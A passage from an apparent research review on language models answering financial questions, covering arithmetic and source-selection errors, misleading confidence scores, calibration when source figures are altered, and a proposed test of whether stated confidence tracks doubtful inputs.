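But even exact calculation gives a wrong result if the model gives the calculator a figure for the wrong company or period. FinAgent-RAG made 25 arithmetic errors, compared with 208 for DeepSeek-V3 with a basic setup. The number of errors on questions that needed several tables was almost the same, at 77 compared with 76. In one of these, the system needed a company's total revenue to work out the share from Asia-Pacific. It used $4,892m, which included sales between the company's own divisions, when the expected figure was $4,731m. The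 share is 26.2% with the first total and 27.1% with the second. The mistake is understandable, because the question asked about "total segment revenue" and the passage used the same words for the $4,892m.

Parekh, Tiwari and Saxena (2026), in *CIFQA*, tested models on 101 calculations about bank deposits and gave them the formulas and interest rates. GPT-5.3 got 45% right, Gemini 3 got 70% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 84%. A system that passed every calculation to fixed Python code got 95.5%. The researchers blame unreliable arithmetic for the models' lower scores, but they count every wrong result as an "arithmetic hallucination", including those caused by choosing the wrong interest rate or mishandling a leap year. They also contradict themselves about whether the three commercial models could use tools.

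The more informative test changed the language model and kept the code the same. The system scored 95.5% with Llama-Scout-17B, 89.6% with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 68.8% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Since the code did the same arithmetic each time, the differences must come from how the models read the questions and set up the calculations.

A system can display high confidence next to the wrong company's results. When Rajpurohit and colleagues asked their system how NVIDIA's revenue and margins had changed in the last quarter, it reported revenue of $7.10bn, up 7.6%. Python had calculated the percentage correctly, and a checking program had confirmed that every number matched the system's notes, but the figures came from a sample file about AMD, a different chip company. The system also displayed a confidence of 0.87, which a reader could easily mistake for confidence in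 the answer. The confidence score covered only whether the system had chosen the right type of processing for the question.

### Does confidence fall when the inputs are doubtful?

Rajpurohit and colleagues also tested what happens when the source contains a wrong figure. For 60 questions about company filings, they changed the key figure in each passage by 18% to 27%. Mistral-7B answered each question five times, and the researchers used the agreement between its answers as a measure of confidence. Agreement was 55% with the original passages and 59% with the altered ones, while accuracy fell from 50% to zero.

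The model reads the same wrong figure each time, so its repeated answers agree and comparing them can't reveal an error in the source. Checking the answers against the altered passages caught 35% of the errors, compared with 77% for the original passages. The 77% is the most one could expect an independent copy of the evidence to catch.

The altered passages contained no signs of doubt, so this result doesn't show that models ignore such signs. A careful person who read only the altered passage would have been just as sure. Agreement between repeated answers also differs from the confidence a model states when asked.

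FinAgent-RAG's results suggest that accepted answers are less reliable in harder cases. The system accepts an answer if it passes the system's own checks or if the model's adjusted confidence is above 80%. Answers accepted after one round of searching were right 81.3% of the time, compared with 68.3% for those that needed three rounds. Readers would need to see that difference, which a simple "accepted" label hides. Shu and colleagues don't report how the confidence scores changed between rounds.

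A more direct test would vary how doubtful the inputs look and measure both confidence and accuracy:

1. Choose figures that their publishers later revised, such as early estimates of economic growth, so that the testers know the final values.
2. Prepare a clear and a doubtful version of the sources for each question. The doubtful version might round more coarsely, omit the period, label a figure as provisional or add a second source that disagrees.
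3. Ask the model for a figure, a 90% range and the probability that the figure is right within a stated margin. Let software do the arithmetic, so that calculation errors don't affect the comparison.
4. Compare the change in stated confidence with the change in accuracy.

*NOVA* (2026) already uses a suitable format, in which the model reads retrieved passages and gives an answer with a confidence between 0% and 100%. If accuracy fell from 95% to 60% between the clear and doubtful versions, a drop in confidence from 95% to 90% would show that the model lowers its confidence for doubtful inputs, but not nearly enough. The 90% ranges should contain the final value about 90% of the time in both versions, so they must be wider when the inputs are worse.

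The test also needs harmless changes, such as reordering the pages, because a model that becomes less confident after any change isn't assessing the evidence. Some figures labelled provisional should turn out to be as accurate as final ones. Otherwise a model could do well by lowering its confidence whenever it reads the word "provisional", regardless of how much the figure is likely to change.
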